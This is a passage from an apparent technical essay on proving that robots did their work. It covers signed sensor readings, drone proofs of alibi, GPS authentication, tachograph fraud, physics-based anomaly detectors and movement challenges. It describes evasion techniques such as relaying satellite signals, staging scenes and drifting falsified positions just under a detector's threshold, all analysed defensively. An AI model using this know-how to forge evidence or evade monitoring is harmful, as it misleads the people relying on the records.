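In the second design, each sensor has its own key and signs its own readings. The signature doesn't depend on the phone's software, but the sensor needs a processor that can sign, which adds cost and uses energy.

Saroiu and Wolman put one secure counter in the phone's central security chip, because a secure clock in every sensor would be harder to provide. Each sensor increases the counter whenever it takes a reading. Suppose a delivery robot used the same scheme to photograph a parcel on a doorstep. It would take a signed GPS reading with time t₁ and counter value c₁, then the photograph with counter value c₂, then another GPS reading with t₃ and c₃. The verifier checks that c₁ < c₂ < c₃, that the same chip signed all three counter values, and that t₃ − t₁ is less than, say, a minute. The camera must then have taken the picture within that minute, even though it has no clock.

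The verifier also has to confirm that the camera and the GPS receiver belong to the same robot. During registration, the central chip and every sensor sign the same nonce, and the verifier stores their public keys. A dishonest owner can register a camera that isn't on the robot. The robot would need another source of trusted time indoors, where GPS reception is poor.

*Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors* (Liu, Saroiu and colleagues, 2012) points out that signing only the reading can be insecure. Some GPS devices have a simulated mode in which they report made-up locations, and a signing chip that works correctly would sign those too. The signature should therefore cover the sensor's settings as well as its reading. For a camera, these include the resolution, exposure, flash and everything else that affects the picture. Legitimate processing can also make genuine data fail the check,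 because cropping a photograph invalidates its signature. The paper's solution is to attest the program that does the cropping and have that program check the original signature first. A robot that sends a summary of its camera footage would need to do the same with the program that produces the summary.

### The path of a reading

Suppose the bottle robot's gripper contains a force sensor. When the fingers lift the bottle, the bottle's weight slightly bends a piece of metal. A transducer turns the bending into a small voltage, and a converter turns the voltage into a number. A driver, the program that operates the sensor, fetches that number over a wire and converts it to grams. The control application uses this reading to decide whether the gripper is holding anything, and the network software sends the reading to the customer.

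| What signs the reading | Changes that the signature exposes | What may be false already |
|---|---|---|
| Network software | Changes on the way to the customer | Anything the robot's own programs did to the number |
| Control application | Also changes by the network software | The value the application received, or its own processing of it |
| Driver in a protected part of the processor | Also changes by the operating system and ordinary programs | The number that arrived over the wire, or the driver's conversion to grams |
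| Sensor chip, just after the converter | Also changes on the wires inside the robot | The voltage, the chip's settings, or the object on the sensor |

Digital signatures apply to numbers, not voltages, so a sensor's signal always passes through a short analogue stage before it is signed. Fu and Xu (2018) describe attacks on that stage, such as sound that disturbs a drone's gyroscope until it produces false output.

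Shen and colleagues' attack on the robot arm succeeded because it took place before the first signature in the table. *SensorGuard-RV* (Noori and Shepherd, 2026) lists several attacks closer to the sensor, including one in which injected commands changed the operating modes and sampling rates of a drone's sensors. The measurements were still genuine, but they were no longer the ones the flight controller expected. Protected processors have also had flaws. One in Qualcomm's trusted environment let a trusted application read sensor data from a connection that another had opened.

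### Protecting the path inside the machine

*Privacy-from-Birth* (De Oliveira Nunes, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) presented VERSA, which controls which programs on a small microcontroller may read a sensor. No program may do so by default. A trusted remote controller sends a token that authorises one run of a particular program. Hardware beside the processor then lets that program read the sensor, provided it runs from first instruction to last without interruption. If anything interferes, the chip resets and erases its working memory.

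VERSA resembles APEX, which several of the same researchers built, but it prevents violations instead of detecting them afterwards. The researchers describe it as practical for very small devices, because it adds minimal hardware and leaves the processor's core unchanged. The resets would be a more serious problem on a robot, since an arm shouldn't lose its controller mid-movement whenever something interrupts a sensor reading.

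VERSA keeps malicious software from reading the sensor's measurements, which matters if a cleaning robot carries a microphone through somebody's home. But the customer with the bottle mainly wants to know that nobody changed the reading, and VERSA would need to be combined with a signature or a proof of execution to show that.

SensorGuard-RV concentrates on integrity as well as secrecy. Noori and Shepherd take the driver out of the path, so that a reading can travel through untrusted software and memory without anybody being able to forge it:

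1. At start-up, trusted software sets the sensor's range and sampling rate.
2. It then flips a switch that works only once until the next reset. From then on, a fixed piece of hardware has sole control of the sensor, and no software can read the raw data or change the settings.
3. For each measurement, that hardware encrypts the reading and computes an authentication tag with a key that software cannot access. It also attaches a sequence number.
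4. Ordinary software carries the resulting packet to the processor.
5. A new processor instruction checks the tag and the sequence number. It releases the reading only if the tag is correct and the number is higher than the last one it accepted. A random value chosen at each start-up makes packets from before a reset useless.

The team built this on a reprogrammable chip and used a common accelerometer as the sensor. A protected reading took 51.9 microseconds to reach the processor. Reading the accelerometer took 94% of that time, while encryption and decryption together took only 30 of the 5,191 clock cycles. The system could handle 19,015 readings per second, 5.3% more than with an ordinary software driver, probably because dedicated hardware replaced the driver's slow handling of individual bytes. The accelerometer produced only 100 new measurements per second, so the system was more than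 fast enough.

Signing increased the number of logic units from 1,954 to 5,104 and the estimated power from 118 to 368 milliwatts. The extra quarter of a watt would matter a great deal for a battery-powered wall sensor, but very little for a robot with motors.

SensorGuard-RV authenticates readings only as far as the processor, however. Both ends of the path share a key that never leaves the device, so a distant customer can't check the packets. The robot would still need something like a proof of execution to show what its program did with the verified reading. The sequence number shows the order of readings but not their age, so malicious software could deliver a packet late. The design also doesn't protect against an owner who uses a soldering iron to replace the accelerometer or the wires that connect it to the board.

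### A drone's alibi

In *AliDrone* (2018), Liu, Hojjati and colleagues used signed readings to prove a complete claim about a robot's behaviour, that a drone stayed out of a forbidden zone. They call the evidence a proof of alibi, and it works like an alibi in a criminal case. If witnesses saw a suspect in Paris at noon and again at one o'clock, the suspect can't have been in London in between.

An auditor, such as an aviation authority, keeps a list of circular no-fly zones that property owners have registered. Before a flight, the drone's operator asks for the zones in the area. During the flight, trusted hardware on the drone takes positions from the GPS receiver and signs each one together with its time. Afterwards, the operator gives the signed positions to the auditor, who knows the drone's public key.

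A list of positions doesn't directly show where the drone was between them, so AliDrone adds a speed limit. Suppose the drone was at one point at time t₁ and at another at time t₂, and can fly no faster than vmax. If it visited some third point on the way, let d₁ and d₂ be that point's distances from the two known positions. The drone had to cover at least d₁ + d₂ in the time available, so

d₁ + d₂ ≤ vmax(t₂ − t₁).

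The points that satisfy this condition fill an ellipse with the two known positions as its foci. If the ellipse doesn't touch a forbidden zone, the drone can't have entered that zone in the interval. The auditor repeats the test for every pair of consecutive positions and every zone.

The width of the ellipse determines how close to a zone the drone can fly and still prove its innocence. For two positions a distance D apart, the ellipse extends to each side by

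½ √[(vmax(t₂ − t₁))² − D²].

Liu and colleagues set vmax at 100 miles per hour, or 44.7 metres per second, the legal limit for drones in the United States. With positions 2 seconds and 40 metres apart, the drone could have flown up to 89.4 metres between them, and the formula gives a margin of about 40 metres on each side. With positions 1 second and 20 metres apart, the margin falls to about 20 metres. At five positions per second, the most their receiver could deliver, the margin for a drone moving at the same 20 metres per second is about 4 metres.

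Signing five positions per second all the time would waste computing power, so the drone takes a signed position only when it is about to need one. It keeps track of its distance from the nearest zone, D₁ at the last signed position and D₂ now. If the receiver updates R times per second, the drone signs a new position when

D₁ + D₂ < vmax(t₂ − t₁ + 2/R).

The 2 in this formula covers the worst case, in which the drone is vmax/R closer to the zone by the next update and has had 1/R more seconds to make a detour. When the drone is far from any zone, minutes can pass between signatures without weakening the proof.

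### Tests in a car

Liu and colleagues tested AliDrone on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, with a separate GPS receiver. For the field tests, they recorded positions while driving a car rather than flying a drone, and later replayed them to the signing software.

In the first test, the car started about 30 feet outside a five-mile zone around an airport and drove away for 12 minutes. AliDrone needed 14 signed positions, whereas signing once per second would have produced 649.

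The second drive went about a mile through a residential area, where the team treated each of 94 houses as a zone with a radius of 20 feet. At its closest, the car was 21 feet from a zone. Signing twice per second left 39 intervals in which the car could in theory have entered a zone, and signing three times per second left nine. AliDrone's adaptive method did as well as signing five times per second, but failed once, when the car was 25 feet from a zone and the receiver missed an update. The missed update doubled the gap to 0.4 seconds, in which a drone at top speed could fly 17.9 metres, enough to cover the 25 feet (7.6 metres) to the zone and come back.

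On the residential drive, signing used an average of 0.3% of the computer's memory and, with 1,024-bit RSA keys, 1.5% of its processing capacity. Keys of that length are too short by current standards. With 2,048-bit keys, three signatures per second took 16.8% of capacity. Five per second would need about 28%, but the software ran on one of four processor cores and could use at most 25%, so the prototype couldn't keep up. This is probably solvable. Liu and colleagues suggest signing the whole flight at once at the end, and modern elliptic-curve signatures require much less computation than RSA ones.

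AliDrone's geometric check assumes that drones obey the legal speed limit of 100 miles per hour, but racing drones can exceed it. If two recorded positions are 2 seconds and 40 metres apart, AliDrone would clear the drone of entering a zone 50 metres to the side, but a drone capable of 60 metres per second could have entered it between the two readings. An operator willing to enter a forbidden zone may also be willing to speed, so the auditor should use the fastest speed the drone can physically reach. The formula also treats each position as exact. If the receiver can be wrong by e metres, the auditor should add 2e to the right-hand side of the condition, which makes a considerable difference when the whole margin is 4 metres.

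AliDrone's security argument assumes that the GPS hardware works correctly and receives no false signals, and it excludes side-channel attacks, which recover a key from clues such as timing or power use. The first two assumptions are hard to accept when the suspect owns the drone. In the prototype, the receiver plugs into exposed pins on the computer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could connect a device that outputs false coordinates, which the trusted hardware would sign. They recommend building the receiver into the drone's electronics. Even then, the signature shows only where the receiver was, so an operator who can remove the signing unit could fly it along a legal route on another drone.

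### Authenticated satellite signals

A false signal can make a GPS receiver give a false reading even if nobody has tampered with the receiver. The format of civilian GPS signals is public, and the ordinary signals carry no authentication, so anyone with suitable radio equipment can generate them. Liu and colleagues point to existing defences, but concede that the problem is harder when the attacker owns the drone.

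Each signed position and its timestamp come from the same receiver. An operator can therefore feed the receiver false signals with tomorrow's date, get a record of an innocent flight signed today, and submit it after the real flight tomorrow.

Europe's Galileo satellites offer a partial remedy called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). The European Union declared it operational in July 2025, and European rules for the newest tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours, already call for it. Each satellite broadcasts a message with its orbit and clock data, which a receiver uses to work out its own position. With OSNMA, the satellite adds a tag computed with a secret key and publishes the key about half a minute later. The receiver checks that the key belongs to a chain signed by Galileo's operator, then uses the key to check the tag. An attacker learns the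 key too late to forge the message, provided that the receiver's clock is roughly right.

Galileo's navigation message authentication (OSNMA) prevents anyone from forging signals from scratch, including future ones, because only Galileo knows the future keys. But the trusted hardware must do the check itself, because OSNMA adds no protection if the owner can plug in a device that supplies false coordinates.

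OSNMA also doesn't stop an attacker from rebroadcasting real signals. A receiver calculates its position from signal arrival times, but OSNMA authenticates only the data the signals carry. A drone's owner could place an antenna on a permitted route, relay everything it picks up to the drone by radio, and shield the drone's own antenna from the sky. The drone's receiver would then calculate the position of the other antenna, and every tag would still be correct.

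The relay adds a delay, but the receiver may not be able to detect it. Radio waves take about 10 microseconds to travel 3 kilometres, and a quartz clock that is wrong by one part in a million drifts by that much in ten seconds. A more precise clock would help, as would distance bounding, which times a device's reply to a radio challenge to calculate the farthest away it could be.

### Missing readings

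Signed readings can still mislead if the prover chooses which ones to hand over. A drone operator could stop the signing software just before a forbidden zone, fly across, and restart it on the other side. Every signature would be valid, and none of the signed positions would be inside the zone.

AliDrone prevents this by placing the burden of proof on the operator. Unless the record shows that the drone must have stayed out of a zone, the auditor concludes that it went in. A gap in the record enlarges the ellipse of places the drone could have reached. If two consecutive signed positions are 40 metres and 30 seconds apart, the drone could have gone about 670 metres to either side, and any zone within that distance counts against the operator. This holds whether the operator deleted the missing positions or never recorded them.

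The alternative is to require the property owner to prove that the drone entered. *Hardware-Assisted Privacy Enforcement in Commercial Drone-as-a-Service Applications* (Liu, 2021), a doctoral thesis that develops AliDrone further, notes that one commercial drone-detection system cost $340,000, plus $44,000 a year for maintenance. Few homeowners would buy one. The operator can produce evidence far more cheaply and decides whether the recording continues, so it's reasonable to make the operator bear the consequences of gaps in the recording.

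The rule improves soundness but reduces completeness somewhat. In the residential test, the car never left the road, yet one missed GPS update left the driver without an alibi. Under a strict reading, an honest drone operator in the same position would face a penalty for a fault lasting a fifth of a second. Operators can reduce this risk by flying farther from the zones. To keep its alibi through a gap of t seconds at any speed, the drone has to stay more than vmax·t/2 away, which is about 9 metres for one missed update and 22 metres for a full second. Signing the positions on board and sending them later also helps, since a lost radio connection then leaves no gap.

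Counters help but can't replace the rule. If a sensor numbers its signed readings and the customer receives 41, 42 and 44, somebody has withheld 43. But if the owner switched the sensor off for ten minutes, the numbers continue without a break, and only the timestamps show the gap. The auditor also needs to know that a flight took place. AliDrone requires each drone to carry a visible identifier, so that a property owner who sees one nearby can report it. The operator must then produce positions from before and after the sighting. Liu and colleagues propose a privacy extension in which the operator encrypts every position under a separate key and reveals only those two.

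The rule matters most for claims that something did not happen. A robot's owner who wants payment for a delivery needs a reading that supports the claim, so missing data already weakens the owner's case. But if the claim is that a cleaning robot never entered the bedroom, an empty record would support it unless the customer requires continuous readings. Under AliDrone's rule, a robot that can move at half a metre per second could have gone 2.5 metres and come back during a ten-second gap. If the bedroom door was closer than that when the gap began, the owner has not proved the claim.

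## Why a valid signature does not make a reading true

Suppose the cleaning robot's record holds a signed position for every second of the afternoon, and none of them is in the bedroom. Every signature is valid and every counter is in order. The robot may still have spent the afternoon in the bedroom, because a signature protects a reading from alteration only after the reading is signed.

Adding more signatures won't solve this, and a short argument explains why. It has two premises:

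- Control: everything the verifier learns about the act passes through equipment or surroundings that the prover controls.
- Imitation: the prover can produce, in time, messages that the verifier can't distinguish from those a real performance would give.

If both are true, the verifier's acceptance doesn't establish that the act took place.

The verifier can only apply some rule to the messages and their arrival times. That rule may combine a hundred sensors with an AI system that examines the video, but it has no way to treat identical messages differently. Let ε measure the quality of the imitation. It is the largest gap, over all the rules the verifier could use, between the chance of accepting a real performance and the chance of accepting an imitation. Let α again be the highest chance of rejecting an honest prover. Then

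Pr(accept | claim false) ≥ 1 − α − ε.

If honest robots pass 99% of the time and the imitation is perfect (ε = 0), a cheat also passes at least 99% of the time. With a flawed imitation (ε = 0.3), the cheat still earns the fee at least 69% of the time. A stricter rule doesn't help against a perfect imitation, because it rejects honest and dishonest robots at the same rate.

The conclusion follows from the imitation premise alone. The control premise explains why imitation is usually possible, since a prover who controls every channel can try to put anything into it. Each premise also suggests a defence. A second observer whom the prover doesn't control makes the control premise false. An unpredictable physical challenge with a short deadline makes it harder for the prover to produce an imitation in time.

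The argument does not settle whether the act took place, and most signed records from honest owners are presumably true. It also does not account for the time and effort that faking takes. Nobody has a reason to fake a bottle pickup if staging it takes ten minutes and the real one takes two, but the customer should worry if one afternoon's preparation lets the owner fake 500 pickups.

Shops accept human couriers' photographs of parcels on doorsteps every day, but they also hear from recipients, who complain if a parcel is missing. The courier doesn't control that channel, so the control premise is false here and the same reasoning doesn't discredit the photographs. A customer who pays for a bottle pickup in an empty hall has no recipient to report a failure.

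### A true recording of a false scene

Trusted hardware weakens the control premise, because if a sealed sensor signs its own readings, the owner can no longer write whatever message they like. The message is now Sign(f(x)), where x is the physical situation around the sensor and f is how the sensor turns x into a number or an image.

The owner can still choose x. They need a different situation, x′, in which the robot hasn't done the job but f(x′) is close enough to f(x). A genuine sensor then accurately records a staged scene. The control premise covers "equipment or surroundings", and sealing the equipment doesn't stop the owner from changing the surroundings.

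Different situations can produce the same reading because every sensor discards most of what is in front of it. A force sensor in the gripper measures only an object's weight, so it can't distinguish a 25-gram bottle from anything else that weighs 25 grams. A camera records a room only as a flat picture. Suppose a hotel pays a robot's owner for each room the robot cleans, and accepts a signed photograph as evidence. If the rooms look alike, the robot could clean one and photograph it repeatedly from slightly different angles. Every photograph would accurately show a clean room, but the hotel would be paying for rooms the robot had not cleaned.

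More sensors make the staging harder. If the hotel also demands a signed position, accurate to a metre, the robot has to visit each room. If it wants the current drawn by the brush motor as well, the brush has to run there and meet some resistance. With enough sensors, cleaning the room may become the easiest way to produce all the required readings, which is what the verifier wants. But the owner can look for shortcuts that the sensors don't detect, such as running the brush without detergent.

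A staged scene is sometimes harmless to the customer. If the owner drops the bottle into the bin by hand while the robot mimes the movement, the customer still gets the clean floor they wanted. The same deception would matter if the customer were testing the robot before buying it, or needed a record of which machine had handled a dangerous object.

### Four ways to get a signed "25 grams"

Suppose the gripper comes up without the bottle, but the customer receives a signed reading of 25 grams, the bottle's weight. The signature is valid whether the false value came from the scene, the sensor, the software that handled the reading before signing, or misuse of the signing key.

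If the scene is false, the fingers are holding another 25-gram object, and all the electronics work as intended. The same kind of deception works on other sensors, including the satellite receiver whose signals AliDrone assumed to be genuine.

A false sensor can read 25 even when the robot's fingers are empty. The owner may have replaced the sensor or set it wrongly, but the owner could also be a victim. *SenTrojan* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) demonstrated on 14 sensors that someone who alters a sensor before delivery can later make it malfunction or give false readings.

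Software can falsify a reading by changing a correct 0 from the sensor to 25 before it is signed. The forged robot-arm telemetry that Shen and colleagues reported in September 2026 was introduced this way and passed each of four consistency checks in 87% to 100% of trials. They recommend signing each measurement at the sensor. That would prevent this kind of forgery, but not false readings caused by problems with the scene, the sensor or the key.

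Anyone who has the signing key can use a laptop to sign a made-up reading, such as "25 grams", without a robot. Physical access to the hardware that holds the key can be enough to obtain it, as the 2025 attack on Intel's server processors showed.

A cheat will compare how much effort each method takes. A stolen key is hard to obtain but works for every later job, and malicious software can spread to a whole fleet. Staging a scene takes no technical skill, but the owner has to do it again for each job. Stronger chips make only the electronic methods harder, so better hardware should push fraud towards the sensor and the scene, as has already happened with lorries.

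### The tachograph

European law limits how long lorry drivers may drive without rest, and a tachograph in the cab records when the lorry moves. The driver and the haulage company are like a robot's owner, because they have unsupervised access to the instrument on the road and can earn more if it records less driving. The verifier is an inspector who may see the lorry for only a few minutes.

Anderson (*On the Security of Digital Tachographs*) studied tachograph fraud for the British government in 1997 and 1998, when the instrument still recorded on a waxed paper chart. In a survey of 1,060 British convictions, more than two-thirds of the offenders had exploited weaknesses in the procedure without tampering with anything.

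One common trick involved a company with premises in Dundee and Southampton, about 800 kilometres apart. The journey takes around ten hours, too long for one driver to make every day, so running a lorry each way daily requires four drivers, but the company used two. They set out from opposite ends, met halfway at Penrith, exchanged lorries, put in new charts and drove home. If an inspector stopped one of them, the charts falsely suggested that the driver had spent every other night in Penrith, even though the instruments had recorded the lorries' movements correctly.

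About a quarter of the convicted drivers had interfered with the power or the signals that reached the instrument, while only about 5% had tampered with the instrument itself. Convictions leave out whatever the police can't find. Anderson counted just six convictions for radio-controlled devices that interrupted the signal, although intelligence suggested that their use was becoming widespread. Still, it makes sense that cheats preferred to tamper with the input rather than the recorder, because feeding false data to a sealed instrument leaves it in perfect order. Anderson describes court cases in which an apparently correct tachograph record contradicted police radar evidence.

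When manufacturers replaced the tachograph's mechanical drive with electrical pulses, convictions for tampering with the supply rose tenfold. People in the field generally agreed that cryptography should protect the cable between the gearbox sensor and the recorder in the cab, but Anderson doubted that anyone could load the secret keys safely while cheats were bribing the mechanics who installed the equipment.

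### A second source of motion

Digital tachographs, compulsory in new lorries since May 2006, let inspectors and companies download records with a digital signature. Some drivers then exploited the short gap between the moving gearbox and the sensor that measures it, where there is no digital data to sign. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* (2009), which cites a report by the European Commission's research centre, calls for this gap to be protected against tampering "such as by the use of magnets". A disturbed sensor could report that a moving lorry was standing still, and the tachograph would store and sign that report like any other. Commercial Motor, a British trade magazine, quoted a speaker as saying that nobody had predicted such an easy attack.

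From October 2012, the Commission required new motion sensors either to be immune to magnetic fields or to react to them in a way that made the tachograph record a fault. It also required new tachographs to compare the sensor with at least one independent source of information about the lorry's motion. If the sensor showed zero speed while another source showed movement for more than a minute, the tachograph recorded a "vehicle motion conflict". Companies could keep older tachographs that still worked, so the new equipment came into use slowly.

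"Independent" here means only that the other source must not depend on the motion sensor. It still travels in the same lorry, where the driver can reach it too. Cheating is now considerably harder, because a cheat has to falsify both sources and keep them in agreement, but the control premise remains true.

The regulation of 2009 is no longer in force, but the requirement survived. Satellite positioning now provides the comparison. In its original wording, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) describes the check like this:

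1. At least once every ten seconds, the tachograph calculates the difference between the speed from the satellite receiver and the speed from the motion sensor, ignoring the sign.
2. It collects these differences over the last five minutes of movement, drops the highest fifth and averages the rest. The regulation calls the result a median, though it's really a trimmed mean.
3. It records a conflict if the result stays above 10 kilometres per hour for five uninterrupted minutes of movement.

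Dropping the highest values prevents a brief satellite error from triggering a false alarm. The check doesn't run while the lorry is on a ferry or train, while a workshop is calibrating the tachograph, or when there is no satellite position. As with drones, missing positions need a separate rule, so a moving lorry that receives no position for more than three hours gets a separate fault in its record.

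An inspector can learn of a conflict without stopping the lorry. CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS's *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2023), which contractors wrote for the Commission, explains that tachographs of the generation introduced in June 2019 can transmit certain warnings by short-range radio. One is a true-or-false value that shows whether there was a motion conflict in the last ten days. The guidance treats this value as a way to choose which lorries to inspect, and says officers need to check it at the roadside. This is a sensible use of a consistency check, because a conflict may have an innocent cause.

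### Tachographs today

The latest tachographs also use the OSNMA system to check that satellite data comes from Galileo. All newly registered lorries and buses in the European Union have needed a tachograph with this function since December 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA*. The tachograph requirement spread on 1 July 2026 to vans of 2.5 to 3.5 tonnes that carry other people's goods across borders, according to *Tachographs for international goods transport*, a transports.public.lu page for companies in Luxembourg.

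*From Testing to Operations*, an announcement by the EU's space agency (EUSPA), describes the satellite data as "authenticated, tamper-proof". "Tamper-proof" is too strong, because OSNMA doesn't stop relayed signals. It doesn't protect against jamming either, as the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication adds another layer of protection* acknowledges.

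The newest tachographs have another function that closely resembles a delivery robot's report. When a driver indicates that they are unloading goods, the tachograph stores the position, time and odometer reading. The driver can't simply type in a different place. But the tachograph has no sensor for the goods, so the only evidence that anything was unloaded is the driver's word. The recorded place and time could be correct even if the goods are still on the lorry.

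Fraud hasn't stopped. In November 2026, The Leader's *Two drivers arrested over tampered tachograph on AP-7 near Cartagena* (2026) reported that Spain's Guardia Civil had arrested two lorry drivers on suspicion of falsifying records after a roadside inspection. Three months earlier, Europa Press' *La Guardia Civil investiga a un camionero por manipular el tacógrafo* (2026) reported that the force was investigating a driver over falsified driving times. We can't tell from these cases whether the second source has reduced fraud overall, because the number of arrests depends on how many lorries the police stop and how closely they look.

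The police can stop a lorry and take it apart. The European rules also require workshops to check for manipulation devices and broken seals during inspections. A customer in another city who pays for a robot's work can't examine the robot or have a workshop inspect it, and has to rely on the record.

The record alone can still reveal tampering. Anderson found that the authorities usually detected it through procedural checks, without special equipment. For example, the drive from Dundee to Southampton is longer than 600 kilometres, so a distance counter that shows 600 for the journey must be wrong.

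### Checking readings against physics

Engineers have automated this kind of reasoning for factories, power grids and waterworks. *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a water tank. If an operator opens the intake valve, the water level should rise. If the reported level stays the same, a fault or an attack has affected the valve, the sensor or the controller.

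A detector of this kind predicts the next reading, subtracts the prediction from the reading it receives, and decides whether the difference, called a residual, is suspicious.

The prediction comes from a model. Engineers can derive one from the laws of physics or fit one to past data. A common form is

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ and yₖ = Cxₖ,

where xₖ is the machine's state at step k, uₖ is the command it receives and yₖ is the sensor reading. The matrices A, B and C describe how the state develops, how commands change it and how it shows up in the readings. A simpler model predicts the next reading from earlier readings alone. Urbina and colleagues found that models that include the commands work better, which is a reason for a robot's customer to ask for signed commands as well as signed readings.

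Suppose a delivery robot reports its position along a street once a second. If it last reported 100.00 metres and its wheels are turning at 1 metre per second, the prediction for the next report is 101.00 metres. If it then reports 101.02 metres, the residual is 2 centimetres.

The crudest test raises an alarm whenever a single residual is too large. A better one keeps a running sum S, which starts at zero and changes with each residual r:

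new S = max(0, S + |r| − δ).

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. The allowance δ is slightly larger than an honest robot's typical residual, so the effect of ordinary noise on S fades and only persistent errors accumulate.

Suppose an honest robot's residuals average 2 centimetres, and the customer sets δ at 3 centimetres and τ at 20. Residuals of 2, 1, 4 and 2 centimetres give sums of 0, 0, 1 and 0, all far below τ, so there is no alarm.

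Now suppose the owner can falsify the robot's position but not its wheel speed. They want the record to show the robot farther along the street than it is, so they add a little to the reported position every second. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume there is no other noise.

| Added each second | Growth of S each second | Alarm | False distance at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 27 cm | After 1 second | 30 cm |
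| 8 cm | 5 cm | After 5 seconds | 40 cm |
| 4 cm | 1 cm | After 21 seconds | 84 cm |
| 3 cm | 0 | Never | 18 m after ten minutes, and still growing |

An attacker who changes the robot's recorded position too quickly shifts it by only 30 centimetres and triggers an alarm. If the attacker makes the change slowly enough to stay within the allowance, after ten minutes the record places the robot 18 metres beyond its true position, which on many streets is far enough to put it at a different house.

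The detector would do well in a test with sudden falsifications, and a manufacturer could truthfully advertise that it caught all of them. The customer would learn little from that figure, because a cheat who knows the detector won't choose a sudden falsification. Research on detecting faults in machines goes back more than four decades, but Urbina and colleagues point out that its methods were meant for breakdowns and accidents. Such faults, like a worn bearing, don't adjust to stay below a detection threshold.

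A more useful measure is the greatest damage a cheat can do without an alarm. For the running sum, it follows from the definition. S is always at least as large as the total of all residuals minus δ for each reading. If S never exceeds τ, then after n readings the false distance can't exceed

nδ + τ.

For 600 readings, that is 600 × 3 + 20 = 1,820 centimetres, or 18.2 metres. The crude test does worse. If an honest robot's residual occasionally reaches 6 centimetres, setting the limit for a single residual any lower would cause false alarms. A cheat can then add 6 centimetres every second and gain 36 metres in ten minutes. Urbina and colleagues also found that tests with a memory of past residuals outperformed tests without one.

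They propose comparing detectors by plotting this undetected damage against the rate of false alarms, because a detector can always reduce one by increasing the other. If the customer lowers δ to 2.2 centimetres, the greatest undetected shift falls to 13.4 metres. But an honest robot's residuals now average just below the allowance, so random variation will push S over the threshold more often, and honest owners will lose fees.

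A better test could keep the sign of each residual, because random noise largely cancels out while the cheat's additions all point the same way. This would reduce the damage, but the customer would still have to allow for genuine errors that persist in one direction, such as a worn wheel that makes the robot misjudge its speed by 1%. With an allowance of 1 centimetre per second, the bound is still 6.2 metres after ten minutes.

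Reliable landmarks are more effective. If the robot's true position becomes known once a minute, the false distance starts again from zero each time, and the original test limits it to 60 × 3 + 20 = 200 centimetres. This works only if the owner can't tamper with the landmark, for example by moving a roadside sign from which the robot reads its position.

Whether an error matters depends on the claim. An error of 18 metres ruins the evidence for a delivery to a particular door, but not the evidence that a robot crossed a city. The tachograph check has a tolerance that fits its purpose. A motion sensor that shows 71 kilometres per hour when the lorry is doing 80 stays within the limit of 10 kilometres per hour indefinitely. Over nine hours, the recorded distance would be 81 kilometres short, but the tachograph would still record nine hours of driving, and the rest rules restrict driving time.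 To hide the driving at that speed, the sensor would have to show a stationary lorry, and the difference of 80 kilometres per hour would be far above the limit.

All these bounds depend on signals that the cheat can't falsify. Urbina and colleagues urge designers to state which parts of a system a detector has to trust, because many published designs omit this. The detector in the delivery example trusts the wheel speed. If the owner can falsify that too, they can eliminate the residuals by raising it to match the false positions. An owner who controls every reading can calculate an entire journey from the customer's own model, so the detector compares the model's predictions with readings generated by the same model.

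Someone can stage a scene without falsifying any readings. If the gripper lifts a 25-gram piece of wood instead of the bottle, the motors draw the right current, the joints follow the right path and the force sensor shows the right weight. The residuals are small because the movement took place, and lowering the threshold wouldn't reveal that the bottle is still on the floor.

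## Challenges that only a moving body can answer

An owner can fake a record in advance only if they know what it should contain. A customer can prevent this by asking, once the job is under way, for a movement nobody could have predicted.

Suppose the bottle robot's force sensor reports 25 grams, and the customer suspects the number comes from yesterday's recording. The customer sends ten random bits. The robot must jerk the bottle upwards for each 1 and downwards for each 0, with an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The bottle presses harder on the sensor when it accelerates upwards, so the reading rises to about 30 grams, and it falls to about 20 when the bottle accelerates downwards. Ten bits allow 1,024 patterns, so an old recording has about one chance in a thousand of matching.

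This is a physical challenge, an unpredictable request that the robot can answer only with a movement, a delay or another physical response. It works like a nonce, except that the robot has to move its arm as well as sign with its key. A robot with an empty gripper would fail the test, but one holding a 25-gram piece of wood would still pass.

### Letting a hash choose the movement

Factories often control their machines with programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that usually lack the trusted hardware needed for remote attestation. *PAtt* (Ghaeini, Chan and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for checking a PLC's software through the movements of the machine it controls.

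A PLC works in short, regular cycles. It reads the sensors, runs its control program, sets the motors and then waits for the next cycle to begin. Garcia (2020), in *Feeling Safe and Secure in a Learning-Enabled Cyber-physical World*, a talk by one of PAtt's developers, explains how the check uses that idle time. Put together, the two accounts give roughly this procedure:

1. The verifier sends a fresh challenge.
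2. In the idle time at the end of a cycle, the controller measures its memory by hashing its program and data. It then hashes the result repeatedly.
3. The final value selects one of several possible orders for the arm's operations. Every order does the same work, so the choice doesn't affect the product.
4. The arm carries out the operations in that order, and its sensors record a trace. Each order leaves a different trace.
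5. The verifier knows the correct program, so it can calculate which order the controller should have chosen. It uses a precise model of the arm to predict the trace, compares the prediction with the readings, and checks that the answer arrived on time.

A robot arm can tighten four screws in 24 different orders. Suppose a hash of its program determines which order it uses. If malware has changed the program, the hash will be different, and the arm will probably tighten the screws in the wrong order. It has a 1 in 24 chance of picking the right order by luck, or 1 in 13,824 of doing so in three separate checks.

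Malware could also keep an untouched copy of the program and hash that instead. This takes extra work, which is why the deadline matters. According to Garcia, the verifier times the response to check that the attacker didn't use more than one cycle.

The team built PAtt on a real PLC that controlled a robot arm. They tested it against attackers who manipulated the control program to change the process, report spoofed sensor readings, or both, and it detected them with 97% accuracy. That is a good result for a controller without security hardware, but it doesn't measure soundness, because accuracy normally combines missed attacks with false alarms. In a test with equal numbers of honest and dishonest runs, a detector would score 97% if it missed 6% of attacks and never raised a false alarm, or if it caught every attack and rejected 6% of honest runs. The figure also covers only the attacks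 that the team tried.

PAtt requires somebody to build a precise physical model of every machine, and Athar, Aman and Sikdar argue in *RapidAtt* that this limits how widely it can be used. Their own method needs no such model. It compares randomly chosen sections of a PLC's program with a trusted copy every ten seconds, but this provides no evidence that anything moved.

### A small random wobble

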